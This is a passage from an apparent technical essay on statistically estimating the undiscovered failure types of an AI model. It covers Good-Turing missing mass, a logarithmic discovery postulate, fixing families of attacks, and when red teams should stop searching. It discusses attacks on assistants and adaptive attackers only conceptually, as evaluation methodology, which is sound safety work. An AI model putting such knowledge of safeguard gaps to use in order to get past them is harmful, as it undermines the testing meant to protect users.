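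If the chances of finding the attack in successive rounds are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum grows without limit. The probability that the attack survives m rounds is 1/(m + 1), which falls towards zero. If the chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum never reaches 1, and the attack has a 50% chance of never being found. A company that cuts its search budget quickly after each month without new failures could end up in the second case.

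Fixing whole families of attacks takes far fewer rounds of testing than fixing attacks one at a time. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks in 50 families of 20, and each round tests one attack at random. Fixing all of them individually takes about 7,500 rounds on average, but only about 225 if each fix covers a whole family. This is a good argument for training a detector on a category instead of blocking individual prompts, provided the detector catches the whole category.

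The conditions are hard to meet in practice. Retraining can make a classifier forget older categories, which violates the condition that fixes must last. The number of possible attacks also grows when an assistant gains a new tool or starts handling longer conversations. Majumdar and Chavan show that each attack can still be fixed eventually, but there may never be a day when all of them are fixed.

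Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, offer a more specific picture of how discovery slows down. They propose that, for a product with a fixed set of tasks, tools and rules, the number of failure types found after T failures is at most

A + σ ln T

until the list is complete, where A and σ are constants. They call this a postulate, and they haven't proved it. They chose σ = 1.85 as a cautious value from three published lists of errors, mostly in coding and mathematics. Each list gives only a final count, so it can't show whether discovery followed a logarithmic curve along the way.

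If discovery does follow the curve closely, finding five more types takes about 15 times as many failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many. With 40 types after 2,000 failures, the company would need roughly 30,000 failures to reach 45 types. But the number of types might instead grow as a power of the sample size, as the number of distinct words in a text usually does with the text's length. If it grew with the square root of the sample size, the company would need only about 2,530 failures to reach 45 types.

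The company can check the postulate against its own data. On a logarithmic curve, the chance that the next failure is of a new type is about σ/T. The Good-Turing estimate of the same chance is f₁/T, where f₁ is the number of types seen once, so f₁ should stay close to σ as the sample grows. The company's f₁ is 8, which doesn't fit a σ of 1.85. If σ were 8, the company would need about 3,700 failures to reach 45 types. If f₁ kept rising as the sample grew, a logarithmic curve would describe the data poorly.

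### Attackers, new features and finer types

All of these estimates assume that future failures resemble past ones. Like a measured miss rate, the Good-Turing estimate and the bound on undiscovered defects are therefore much more accurate for ordinary users than for attackers. Jones and colleagues also limited their forecasts of misuse to attackers who don't adapt. Majumdar and Chavan's result allows for attackers, but an attacker needs only one failure that the company hasn't fixed.

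Applying Good-Turing to a red team's results has a similar limit. If the team keeps finding the same few types of failure, it probably won't find many more with its current methods, but another team might. Böhme states the same limit for fuzzing, where the estimates cover only inputs that the fuzzer in use can generate.

New features can make the overall estimate misleading even without attackers. Suppose the assistant has just gained a web browser, and 40 of the 2,000 failures involve it. If five of the eight types seen once are among those 40, the missing mass is 5/40, or 12.5%, for browser failures and about 0.15% for the rest, compared with 0.4% overall. If browser failures grew to half of all failures, the overall missing mass would rise to about 6%. The company should therefore estimate the missing mass separately for each major feature and start a new sample when it launches one. The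 logarithmic postulate also applies only while the product stays the same.

The estimates also depend on what counts as a type. If the company put all 2,000 failures into one type called "unsafe", the missing mass would be 0%. If it treated every differently worded failure as its own type, the missing mass would be close to 100%. Pal and colleagues showed a milder version of this with recordings of people's movements. They divided the same recordings into 14 activities, then into 44 groups by adding the sensor's tilt, and then into 78 by adding the intensity of movement. The share of recordings in groups with too few examples rose each time.

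Chao1 and the logarithmic curve both depend on how researchers sort failures into types. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge this by distinguishing the labels researchers choose from the underlying causes of failure, which nobody can count directly. Forecasts within a category don't require counting types, but they depend just as heavily on how the developer defines a harmful answer.

The company could sensibly count two failures as the same type if it expects one detector to catch both. It should write down this rule before sorting the failures and have two people sort a sample independently. If one person's sorting gives a missing mass of 0.4% and the other's gives 2%, the company needs a clearer rule before it can use either number.

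### When to stop looking

*ARES*, an automated red-teaming system from a 2026 paper, stops by default after 4,000 successful attacks or 15,000 attempts. These limits control costs, but they can't show how many failures remain undiscovered, since the 4,000 successes might be versions of a few attacks.

The company could instead decide how many failures of unseen types it will tolerate, say two per million conversations. With 1,000 failures per million conversations, the missing mass must be no more than 0.2%. The current estimate is 0.4%, so the search should continue. If the number of types seen once stayed at eight, the estimate would reach 0.2% after 4,000 failures. But the company should wait for the plausible upper limit to fall that far, which would take about 7,200 failures, because the estimate could be low by luck.

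The team should also confirm the result on a fresh sample, because if it checks every week and stops the first time the number is low enough, the number may be low only by chance. The stopping rule should hold separately for each major feature.

This rule works for ordinary failures but not for catastrophic ones. Two failures per million conversations would be two a day for this company, which may be tolerable for rude answers but not for instructions for a biological weapon. By the rule of three, showing that unseen failure types occur in fewer than one in 10 million conversations would require reviewing about 30 million conversations and finding no type that appears only once. Even then, the result would apply only to ordinary use.

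For severe failures, a good red team can provide more evidence than a large random sample. In one of Kaur's examples, a team would succeed against a dangerous system 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails, the odds that the system is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the team would succeed against an acceptable system 85% of the time instead, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.5. These rates are invented. A company would have to measure its own team's rates, perhaps by hiding known weaknesses in test systems, but a weakness that nobody thought to plant could still be harder to find.

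After stopping, the company should keep monitoring a random sample of traffic and reopen the search if it launches a feature, changes its policy or sees the number of new failure types rise. It should also reopen the search after a single severe failure of a new type. That failure would raise the estimated missing mass only from 0.40% to 0.45%, so a rule based on the estimate alone would give it little weight.
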